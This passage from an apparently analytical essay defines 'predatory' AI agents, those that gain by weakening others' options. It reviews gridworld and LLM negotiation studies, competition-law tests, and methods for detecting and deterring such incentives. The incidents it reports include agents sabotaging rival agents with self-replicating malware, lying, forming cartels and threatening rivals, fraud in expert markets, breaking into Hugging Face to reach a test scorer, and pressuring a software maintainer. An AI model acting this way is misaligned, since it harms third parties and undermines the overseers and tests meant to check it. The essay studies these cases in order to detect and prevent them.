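These layouts may have been unrepresentative, so the researchers also generated 5×5 grids at random, with 100 layouts in each of four conditions. They compared goal inference, in which the assistant helps the user towards a particular goal, with empowerment maximisation, in which it tries to increase the user's control whatever the goal is. The share of layouts with disempowerment ranged from 27% under empowerment maximisation to 96% under goal inference, in both cases with assistants that could freeze the bystander.

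This order is surprising because knowing what someone wants might seem to allow more precise help. The researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because goal inference treats the bystander's movements as noise. On this account, a bystander who moves around makes it less certain that the user will reach the goal, and freezing the bystander removes that uncertainty.

The percentages depend on how the generator made the layouts as much as on the assistants. The generator put boxes next to the user and kept a layout only if the user could start in a cramped position and both people could reach their goals. In an earlier test, the researchers kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of one hand-made layout and varied only the key and goal locations. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the four exceptions, the goal was in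 the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. This result shows that the effect doesn't depend on the two people's goals conflicting, but all 110 versions had the same hallway. An open room without a bottleneck would give the assistant much less opportunity to do harm.

### Which of these behaviours are predatory

We can sort the behaviours with the earlier question of whether an act would still pay if the target somehow kept its agency.

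| Behaviour | Where the gain comes from | The target's loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a rival in Gathering | The rival stops collecting apples | A means |
| Killing another agent for its energy | The energy | A side effect |
| Pushing a box into the hallway | The user gets out of the corner | A side effect |
| Freezing the bystander | Probably, the bystander stops getting in the way | Probably a means |

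Gathering is the clearest case of predation, because the beam would be useless if a tagged rival could go on collecting apples. In Masumori and Ikegami's test, an agent would gain nothing by killing another if it could find the same energy on the ground, so this case is closer to a biological predator eating its prey. The assistant gains nothing from blocking the bystander, since it would push the box even if the bystander could climb over it.

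Freezing is harder to classify because its only effect is to stop the bystander from moving, so any benefit to the user must come from that. If the noise hypothesis is right, the assistant has a predatory incentive on the user's behalf, though nobody gave it a goal that conflicts with the bystander's. Letting the user and the bystander pass through each other could test this. If the assistant then stopped freezing the bystander, it had been doing it to clear the user's way. Otherwise, the cause might be something else, such as a habit left over from training.

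None of these agents treats another's loss as an end in itself, but a designer can build one that does. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes a computer-game opponent whose objective is to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's, so it would hinder the player even if it gained nothing else by doing so. A third term in the objective keeps it close enough to affect what the player perceives, which makes it more likely to have a chance to interfere later.

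### What the measurements can miss

The reference assistant in the random layouts acts at random, so if it can freeze the bystander, it will sometimes do so. Suppose the bystander would have 2 bits of empowerment with no assistant, 1.2 beside a random one and 1.5 beside the trained one. Under the definition, the trained assistant would empower the bystander, even though the bystander would be better off without it. The 27% could therefore understate the harm compared with having no assistant.

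The empowerment measure covers only the next three steps. It leaves out an exit blocked more than three steps away, even permanently, but fully counts a brief obstruction next to the bystander. Three steps cover much of a 5×5 grid but wouldn't cover much of a building.

The calculation is also simplified. It tries each first action equally often, assumes that everyone, including the assistant, then moves at random, and measures how much the first action reveals about where the person ends up. As in the earlier example of the agent with 100 actions, weighting actions equally understates a person's empowerment when many of the actions lead to the same place. Because the calculation treats the assistant's moves as random, it also cannot distinguish an assistant that happens to be standing in a doorway from one that will never move out of it.

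The people in these grids plan routes to their goals by fixed rules and don't adapt to the assistant's policy as it trains. A real bystander might avoid the hallway, complain to the user, or ask the assistant to move the box. The simulated bystander is probably easier to disempower because it doesn't respond, although real people may not respond either if they don't know that an assistant blocked the door. Gathering is more realistic in this respect because the rival also learns and can get better at dodging.

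### Counting the bystander too

One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

Across the 106 layouts, this change significantly lowered the user's reward and significantly raised the bystander's, compared with the original assistant. The 2025 abstract by Yang and colleagues had described multi-agent versions of empowerment that help one person without harming another. The later results support the claim about avoiding harm better than the claim about helping. In at least one layout, though, both people still did much better than with a random assistant, so the user still got some help there. The researchers leave open whether an assistant should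 accept this loss to the user, since that depends on whose interests it should serve.

The sum doesn't guarantee the bystander's safety either. If an action gives the user 1 bit and takes 0.6 from the bystander, the total rises by 0.4, so the assistant will still choose it. A larger weight on the bystander would prevent that trade but would give the user less help in other situations. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be feasible for one relative in a living room and impractical in a railway station. With equal weights and fifty people nearby, the user's empowerment would be one of fifty-one terms in the sum, and the assistant might spend most of its time helping strangers.

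## Whether stronger language-model agents prey on weaker ones

The assistants in those grids could freeze a bystander or block a hallway. Language-model agents that buy and sell for people mostly exchange messages, so a stronger one has to gain through what it says. Researchers repeatedly tested whether stronger agents gain this way in 2025 and 2026, and people represented by stronger models usually got better terms. In nearly all of these tests, though, the stronger agent had no way to weaken the other.

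### What users of weaker agents lost

The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of its employees. Each employee told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent then traded for them on a budget of $100, without consulting them again. The company ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

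In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. Forty-four items sold in both of these runs, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Over all four runs, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less for the same item than a Haiku buyer did, when the median price was $12. (Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the estimate for the same item is less than half that gap, so differences in what they sold probably explain much of it.)

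The participants didn't seem to notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, a modest difference in satisfaction could easily go undetected.

Opus did better when it faced Haiku, so the first condition for a predator agent plausibly holds. The second condition doesn't hold, because a coin toss assigned Haiku and the Opus agents could do nothing to make Haiku worse. They were like A in the village example, who could charge more when C's costs rose but had done nothing to raise them. If participants object that nobody told them they could get a weaker model, their complaint is against the experimenter. Nobody lost money from being assigned Haiku, because Anthropic honoured only the deals from a run in which every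 agent was Opus.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much worse weak models did than strong ones in simulated sales of cars, electronics and real estate. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. All of these models are now old. Against a strong opponent, the weak buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than a strong buyer did, and the weak sellers received 6.9% to 14.1% less than a strong seller did.

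These are percentages of the price, so the effect on a seller's profit can be much larger. If a seller pays 80 for a product and would normally get 94, a price 14% lower leaves a profit of less than 1 instead of 14. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the figures, and they provide little evidence of what a weak agent would cost someone buying a phone.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six models play three bargaining games. In one, a seller who valued an item at 40 bargained with a buyer who valued it at 60. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as the seller but badly as the buyer, so which model was stronger depended on the role.

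Ríos and colleagues think their results support concerns about "predatory dynamics". Under the three conditions, however, the results count as exploitation rather than predation. In the game where the players split a pot, for instance, the rules gave both players nothing if they failed to agree, so Gemini could not make that fallback any worse for its opponent.

The bargaining results also suggest that models share a weakness called anchoring, meaning that the first number mentioned pulls the final price towards it. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the correlation between opening and final prices was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers rescaled both prices so that the seller's valuation became 0 and the buyer's became 1. Suppose every game opened at 50 and closed at 48.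 With valuations of 20 and 60, the rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.70, and with valuations of 40 and 80 they are 0.25 and 0.20. The rescaled prices would be correlated even though the actual prices never changed. This may have inflated the reported correlations, since the models' opening offers did cluster around 50.

### Losses without a predator

Weak agents also lose money through their own mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the smaller of the two Qwen models exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend, although they had been instructed to avoid this. The seller then moved its price towards that figure, sometimes above the listed retail price, and the buyer accepted. The seller found this weakness by asking a question and exploited it, but the buyer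 could still have refused.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller could make a product for 30 a unit, the buyer could resell it for 60, and they had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. In the main tests, each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so neither side was stronger. Both sides had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. The weakest tier of models still accepted a losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. If a company's agent keeps signing losing contracts, that alone doesn't show that somebody is preying on it.

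When Liang and Xu paired models of different strength from the same company, the stronger one got more of the surplus. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when they swapped roles. As a seller, the stronger model held out for about 0.4 more rounds.

This ranking did not hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured almost all the available value when it bargained with itself, but it kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the best OpenAI and Google models. A model that is good at finding valuable deals can evidently still get a small share of their value.

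Liang and Xu told both agents how fast each side's gains would shrink with every round of delay. In the main tests, these rates accounted for about 14% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus, and the model's strength, as measured by its tier, for about 1%. An agent tended to settle for less when told that its own gains would shrink quickly.

None of this could have revealed a predator like the one in the village, because Liang and Xu set both sides' outside options to zero to study bargaining by itself. Neither agent had an alternative that the other could destroy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes the related criticism that market experiments with language models often involve only two agents and a fixed procedure.

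Tests that allow bargaining only over price, such as Zhu and colleagues', also make bargaining look more adversarial than it often is. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate terms such as delivery speed and the length of a lease. If faster delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, they can share a gain of 6 whatever the price. The agents missed many such gains. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards deals with a high joint value.

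### When the seller knows more

A car owner often can't tell whether a garage did the repair it charged for. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides, so the agents differed in knowledge, not ability.

Four experts competed for four consumers, each of whom was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A solution was worth 10 to the consumer. The expert could see which problem the consumer had and chose between two treatments. The full treatment cost the expert 6 and always worked, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. The expert could also charge for the full treatment after giving the cheap one. A consumer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

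The table shows results over 16 rounds in which consumers could not verify the treatment or recognise an expert they had met before. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same rules.

| Players | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Overcharging | Consumer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, with no stated objective | 99.8% | 61.5% | 1.61 |
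| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 99.4% | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% | 6.23 |

One sentence in the instructions moved the model's fraud from nearly universal to rare, and people committed fraud at a rate between the two. The model also cheated when it had no stated objective, although its prompt told it to act as a participant and find a strategy. It is therefore hard to infer a fixed disposition from any of these figures. Honest experts that maximised the joint payoff lost about 0.8 per round on average.

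Consumers who faced selfish agents still did better than the people in the earlier experiment, because the agents charged less. They lost that advantage when they could recognise individual experts. Their profit fell to 0.87 per round, below the 1.6 they would have got by staying out. They kept coming back because prices were low, and didn't punish the experts that had cheated them. When experts had no stated objective, being able to recognise them raised consumers' profit.

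The consumers knowingly accepted the risk that experts might cheat, but they did not agree to pay for a treatment they would not get. The fraud is still not predation, because an expert who gives the cheap treatment for a big problem saves 4 whether or not the problem then goes away by itself. The fraud depends on the consumer's ignorance, but the rules of the market created that ignorance. An expert would become a predator by prolonging a problem to sell a second treatment, or by telling a consumer that every other expert had closed.

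### Where bargaining becomes predation

Suppose B values a bicycle at 80, A would sell one for as little as 20, and C sells the same model for 50. B's agent won't pay A more than 50, so the price must fall between 20 and 50. Two equally good agents would settle at the midpoint, 35. If A's agent is better and captures five sixths of the range, the price is 45. If A's agent also convinces B's agent that C has sold out, B's agent will pay up to 80, which doubles the range.

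| | B knows about C | B thinks C has sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good agents | 35 | 50 |
| A's agent is better | 45 | 70 |

Moving down the left-hand column is ordinary bargaining, and C limits how much B can lose by it. Moving to the right is predation, because the lie benefits A only by taking away B's alternative. A gains 15 from the lie if the agents are equally good and 25 if A's is better, since the better agent keeps more of the range the lie opens up. So greater skill isn't predatory, but under this simple rule it increases what an agent can gain from predation.

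Many lies don't affect the other side's alternatives. One agent in Project Deal excused a slow reply by claiming it had been busy moving house, which didn't change what anyone could buy. A bluff about one's own limits is harder to classify. In Liang and Xu's tests, buyers who expected strong demand sometimes pretended to expect weak demand so that the seller would ask for less. A successful bluff of this kind leaves the seller worse informed than it was at the start, which silence would not have done. Experienced bargainers expect such bluffs and arguably accept them, but they don't usually accept lies about their alternatives, such as a false report that the shop next door has burned down.

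An agent can also use false listings to make other sellers harder to find. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies markets in which a single agent poses as many sellers. Suppose B's agent looks at three listings chosen at random. If A and C have one listing each, it sees both. If A adds nine more under false names, B's agent has only a 3 in 11 chance of seeing C's. Otherwise, all three listings are A's, though they appear to come from different sellers. A gains from the false listings only if they keep B from finding C, so posting them is predatory.

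Other methods work on the target's agent directly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a buyer with GPT-3.5 paid about 2% more than one with DeepSeek-R1. A merchant that barred the better agents from its website would force buyers to use weaker ones and collect that 2%. A supplier could hold up a delivery it already owed until the buyer was desperate, then charge more for the next contract. An exclusivity clause that the other side's agent fails to read would also work, for the reasons given earlier about small print.

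Whether a high price is predatory depends on the market. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms and choose how much to produce. Both held back production, and average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash equilibrium price. Neither firm weakened the other, and both gained at their customers' expense.

Whether they preyed on those customers depends on why prices stayed high. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to each other, so prices alone can't establish it. If C keeps its price up because A would punish a cut, A is profiting from making B's alternative worse. But A may also profit by luck, because C has misread the market.

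### When agents could attack their rivals

A few experiments let agents do more than bargain. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents the same codebase and conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and they often escalated, in some cases to self-replicating malware.

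This meets all three conditions because an agent got closer to its goal when its rivals could no longer undo its work, it was able to disable them, and they had not agreed to be disabled. If each agent had worked on its own copy of the code, it would have gained nothing from shutting the others down. No agent needed to be stronger than the others. Conflict was unavoidable because the agents could not all finish converting the same code, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents respond to a predatory incentive than of how often they meet one.

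Anderson also reports on Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses run by AI models. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. A cartel takes away customers' alternatives, and a threat can take away a rival's, but a business that keeps a refund gains only the money. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training for business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that models turn on their rivals simply because they become more capable. It agrees with the survival test in the previous section, where most of the models never attacked.

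Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this didn't help either. Their items were not statistically significantly more likely to sell, and they got higher prices almost entirely because they had asked for more to begin with. As buyers, they didn't pay less.

An agent can also harm a rival by mistake. The agents in *Agent Bazaar* undercut one another until they were selling below cost. This is at least as likely to be bad judgement as predatory pricing, because every seller lost money. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the weaker sellers also sold below cost, even though they had no competitor to drive out.

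The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a study in which agents claimed false identities, made up stories and manipulated a group to eliminate rivals. If the rules called for players to eliminate one another, this was no more predatory than a capture in chess, but the same tactics would be predatory in a real market.

### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August and judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. Anderson says they were trying to get the answers. The intrusion was serious and Hugging Face didn't consent to it, but it resembles a burglary more than the burning of the bridge, because on either account the agents were after information and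 would have gained just as much if the company had kept full control of its systems.

Individual steps in such an attack can still be predatory. An intruder that locks out the people who could remove it gains from their loss of control, even if its final goal is only to obtain a file.

A more borderline case comes from the same summer. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project during a test, as part of an attempted attack through that project's software. The maintainer could block the model's aim by refusing, so the model stood to gain from weakening the maintainer's ability to refuse. An honest argument would have left the maintainer as free to refuse as before, but a threat would have reduced that freedom, and approval obtained by hiding what the code did would not have been consent.

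## How to detect a predatory incentive or act

Whether the pressure on that maintainer was predatory depends on why it helped the model, and a transcript may not show this. Competition authorities have a similar problem when a firm's rival goes out of business, because efficient and ruthless firms can leave much the same evidence. One solution is to ask whether the firm's conduct would have been profitable if the rival had survived.

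### Tests from competition law

*An Economic Definition of Predation* (Ordover and Willig, 1981) proposes that a practice is predatory if it pays only because it drives a rival out. Suppose an action that ruins a rival earns a firm 110 but would have earned 100 if the rival had remained able to compete. If another action would have earned 105 with the rival still there, the firm gave up 5 to get rid of the rival, so its action was predatory. If the best alternative would have earned only 95, the action wasn't predatory, because the firm would have chosen it anyway.

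The comparison has to assume that the rival, C, competes. A could earn more by fixing prices with C than by undercutting it, but refusing to join a cartel doesn't count as a sacrifice in this comparison.

Werden (2006) favours a related test, which counts conduct as exclusionary only if it would make "no economic sense" apart from its tendency to eliminate competition. In the village, A gives up 2 to burn the bridge and would gain nothing if B could still reach C, so burning it fails the test. A gives up 2 for the filter and gains 3, so the filter passes.

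A test that only compares prices with costs, like the one courts use for predatory pricing, would not flag the fire as predatory, because A charges 10 and its costs, including the fire, are only 3. Salop (2006), in *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard*, points out that such a rule would let a firm burn down a rival's factory if the arsonist's fee was modest.

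Ordover and Willig would first check whether predation could be profitable. If B had several other sellers on its own bank, or the villagers could rebuild the bridge overnight at no cost, A would gain nothing from the fire, and there would be no need to examine A's motives.

### How the tests go wrong

Suppose again that A can sell the charcoal from the bridge for 3. A then profits from the fire even if B can still reach C, so the fire passes the no-economic-sense test. This is a false negative, because the test doesn't count the 6 that A gains from B's loss. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in May 2009, makes the same objection, that a single dollar of innocent profit could protect conduct that does tremendous harm.

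A stricter version of the test compares the innocent profit with what the firm would have earned from a lawful alternative. If the charcoal sold for 2.50, A would earn 0.50 from the fire without B's loss but would have earned 1 from the filter, so the fire would fail the test. The result depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. With hindsight, it is easy to think of a more profitable plan that the firm may not have known about.

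It can also be unclear which profits count as innocent. In one of Salop's examples, a dominant firm sells 500 units at a price of 60 and a unit cost of 50. If it pays suppliers 500 to stop serving its closest rival, it can sell 100 more units and raise the price to 100. The extra units would have earned it 1,000 at the old price, so the payment seems profitable even without the price rise. But the firm would not have sold those units if the rival had kept its supplies. Salop calls the treatment of such profits contentious. The definition of a predator agent suggests leaving them out, because they come from the rival's loss. Without them or the price rise, the firm loses the 500 it paid.

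The opposite error is to condemn a useful investment. Suppose the filter costs 20 and adds 3 a day to A's profit. After five days A has earned back only 15, so a test covering just those days would show a sacrifice of 5. But B has lost nothing, and the filter pays for itself on the seventh day. Almost every new factory or product shows a loss like this at first. A longer test period fixes this example, but the investigator must then estimate later profits and how rivals would have responded. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) shows how to build tests that account for such changes over time.

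Even when these tests work, they provide better evidence of purpose than of harm. In Salop's example, a firm burns down one of many equally efficient factories, but customers may pay no more than before because the other producers can expand. Ordover and Willig's definition also covers only rivals that leave the market, so it doesn't apply to a chain store whose reputation deters rivals from entering.

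The Department of Justice concluded that no single test worked well in every situation. Where no specific rule applied, it preferred to ask whether the harm to competition was out of proportion to the benefits, ignoring any benefit to the firm from weaker competition. The charcoal fire would probably fail this test, since B loses 6 and the fire's only other result is a profit of 1. Applying the test requires an estimate of how much B lost.

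### Choosing a reference policy

We measure B's loss by comparing B's agency under A's actual policy with B's agency under a reference policy, another way A might have behaved. Suppose A leaves the bridge standing but charges B a toll of 1. B's outside option falls from 6 to 5, A raises the price of water to 5, and B ends up with a surplus of 5. Whether B has lost anything depends on the reference policy.

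| Reference policy for A | B's surplus under the reference | B's loss from the toll |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 1 |
| Choose at random between doing nothing, buying the filter and burning the bridge | 4 | −1 |
| Burn the bridge, as sellers in the next village do | 0 | −5 |
| Sell water at cost | 9 | 4 |

The toll appears to have helped B in the two middle rows. In the bottom row, A would have disempowered B even by changing nothing.

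*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of bystander disempowerment that has the same problem. In one of the paper's grids, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant learns to leave the box alone, because freeing the bystander never helps the user. The measure compares this assistant with a random one, which would sometimes move the box, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander. It would not count as disempowering if it were compared with an assistant that never moved anything.

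The best reference for detecting predation is usually A doing nothing, because A then doesn't interfere with B. But this reference can mislead if B already relies on A. If A has always rowed B across the river, B would be stranded if A did nothing, so even a ferry with a very high fare would seem to help B. An investigator should therefore choose the reference before seeing the results and report whether other reasonable choices would change the verdict. A loss of agency found this way could still have been an accident.

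### Causal influence diagrams

We can draw a diagram of what affects what to look for a predatory incentive before anyone has acted. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which have one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its payoff (its "utility"), and a third for everything else. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

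The village has two chains of arrows from A's decision to its profit:

> Burn the bridge? → B's options → price of water → A's profit
>
> Burn the bridge? → charcoal and the cost of the fire → A's profit

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining that an agent follows a best policy, but one variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if this can change its expected payoff, whichever best policy it follows.

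With the charcoal, A's best policy is to burn the bridge, and it ends up with 10. If we keep the fire and the charcoal but give B the options it would have had with the bridge standing, A ends up with 4. A therefore has an incentive to control B's options, which the no-economic-sense test missed.

For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the payoff. If there is no such chain, as when A's shop is closed, an investigator can rule out the incentive without knowing any of the amounts involved. When the shop is open, the filter affects the price through the quality of A's water, but a chain runs through B's options only if the filter could also put C out of business.

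The presence of a chain is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the incentive could exist for some set of numbers, not its size or direction. The heavy boat that needs two rowers also has such a chain, but A wants B to be strong. The investigator still has to check whether A's payoff rises as B's agency falls.

The diagram must also be correct. Everitt and colleagues note that some of the arrows often follow from how a designer built the agent and its objective. That helps with a recommendation program rewarded for clicks, since its posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. It helps less in an open market, where an agent might find a way to affect its rival that the diagram omits. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in these diagrams.

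### An experiment with guaranteed options

Ordover and Willig's assumption that the rival survives can be turned into an experiment. In half of the runs, the target's options are open, so the agent can damage them. In the other half, the experimenter guarantees them, for example by providing a public boat whenever the bridge is down. Everything else stays the same. In the village, A's profit would be:

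| A's conduct | B's options open | B's options guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bridge alone | 3 | 3 |
| Burns the bridge | 7 | 1 |
| Burns the bridge and sells the charcoal | 10 | 4 |

In the first of the experiment's two parts, the experimenter dictates A's conduct and records A's payoff. Burning the bridge earns A 6 more when B's options are open than when they are guaranteed, with or without the charcoal. That difference is the value to A of weakening B, and the experimenter can measure it even if A would never choose to burn the bridge.

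In the second part, the agent chooses for itself. If it burns the bridge when B's options are open but not when they are guaranteed, this is good evidence that it acts on the incentive. With the charcoal, however, a profit-seeking agent burns the bridge in both cases, so comparing only its choices would repeat the earlier false negative. Varying the cost of the fire solves this. With B's options open, the agent should be willing to pay up to 9, with 6 coming from the higher price and 3 from the charcoal. With the options guaranteed, it should stop at 3, so the difference is again 6.

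The guarantee has to protect B's options. Paying B 6 after each fire would make up for B's loss, but A could still charge 10, so it would have as much reason as before to burn the bridge. The agent also needs to know about the guarantee, or it may burn the bridge in both cases by mistake. A program can learn this by trial and error, and a language model can read it in the instructions, but an odd sentence about a public boat may make the model suspect a test. One precaution is to mention a boat in every run and vary only whether it operates when the bridge is down.

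The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how often the agent attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 30% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 60 independent runs in each condition. Detecting a fall from 3% to 1% takes more than 750 in each. If an agent never attacks in 300 runs, its true rate could still be about 1%. Repeating one scenario also shows little about others, so the experimenter should vary the story, the wording and, for agents trained from scratch, the training run. Wording matters a great deal, as the change in GPT-4o's attack rate in the survival test showed.

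The logs should record every action, price and message, including messages to third parties, since A might pay C to leave. They should also show what B could have done at each point, as well as what B bought. Any reasoning the agent writes out may suggest explanations, but the comparison doesn't rely on it.

The experimenter must be able to restart the situation from the same point, change B's options and run the agent many times, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. The experimenter also needs a good measure of the agent's payoff, which is easy to find in a market and harder to find for an assistant with vague instructions.

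An outsider who has only the records of a system already in use can't run this experiment. The nearest substitute is to compare customers who have a secure alternative, such as a long contract with another supplier, with customers who don't. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the result would be less convincing.

### Estimating empowerment from a language model's records

For an agent that works through text, it is hard even to list the states it can reach. A web page can describe the same situation in many ways, and a method that counts each description as a new state will fail. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, get around this with a method called EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment from records of what an agent saw and did:

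1. A language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
2. One predictor sees the current observation and learns to pick out what the agent really saw later from a set of decoys taken from other records.
3. A second predictor does the same but also sees the agent's action.
4. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

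If the second predictor does no better than the first, the agent's actions make no detectable difference to what follows.

Song and colleagues checked these estimates in two small text games, moving around a grid and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions, the typical error in the grid was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting.

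They then applied the method to agents using copies of real websites. In three of the four domains, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no such relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all the websites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

The exceptions show that the estimate can be high for reasons other than control. One Qwen model did badly on a copy of Reddit but had a high empowerment estimate because 40% of its attempts ended up on the real internet. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher estimates because they made up invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. This is a problem for detecting sabotage, because B's estimated empowerment might rise if A broke B's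 tools so that each failed with a different message.

The most relevant result comes from a test in which Song and colleagues hid the administrator's username and password on a website. One agent based on GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation. A monitor could use jumps in this estimate to find the moments when an agent gains control, without a list of forbidden actions. But the jump would look the same whether the agent had permission to log in or had just locked out everybody else.

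The method's cost scales fairly well. On the websites, it added about 5% to the cost of running the agents, and the estimates stabilized with about half of the data. Song and colleagues still describe more complex environments as an open challenge, and the models they tested are now old.

A larger limitation here is that they measured the acting agent's own control. They note that empowerment doesn't measure indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is how a negotiating agent would do most of its damage. To study predation, one would apply the method to the target's records, both with and without the suspected predator present. Ordinary records would still not show the loss of a bridge that B never used. To detect such a loss, a tester could replace B with a stand-in that pursues many goals, including some that require crossing the river.

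### What each method can show

| Method | Incentive | Act | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-economic-sense test | Misses it if the act also pays for another reason | Suggests its purpose | No |
| Target's agency against a reference | No | Shows a loss, but not the motive | No |
| Causal influence diagram | Can rule it out, but doesn't give its size or direction | No | No |
| Guaranteed options | Measures it | Shows whether the agent responds to it | No |
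| Empowerment from the target's records | No | May show a loss of control | No |

The methods work best together. A diagram takes little work and can show which of the target's options are worth testing. Evaluators can then measure the incentive with the experiment, and monitor for attacks once the agent is in use.

None of these tests can establish consent. Boxers agree to fight, but each gains from the other's weakness and acts on it, so the guaranteed-options experiment would give the same result for a boxing match as for a mugging. Investigators need separate evidence of what B knew and whether it could refuse. They could add runs in which B learns the full terms beforehand and can refuse without losing any of its existing options. If B then refuses the small-print contract it used to sign, its earlier signature was poor evidence of consent. Even if B still signs, A may have shaped what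 B wants, or the deal may harm a third party.

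## How to remove the incentive

Suppose investigators establish that A burned the bridge so it could charge more, and that B never agreed. A court can make A compensate B, which may also discourage future fires. The village could instead give B another way across, so that burning the bridge would be pointless. The table shows A's expected profit under each remedy, and under a court that makes mistakes.

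| Remedy | A does nothing | A buys the filter | A burns the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B recovers its loss of 6 after 60% of fires | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| The same, but the court also wrongly fines A 6 for 25% of filters | 3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| B has a second crossing that A can't damage | 3 | 4 | 1 |

### Making the predator pay

If B recovers its loss with probability q, A earns 7 − 6q on average by burning the bridge. A earns 4 by buying the filter, so liability deters A only when q is above ½. If there were no filter to buy, A could earn only 3 without burning the bridge, and q would have to be above ⅔ to deter it.

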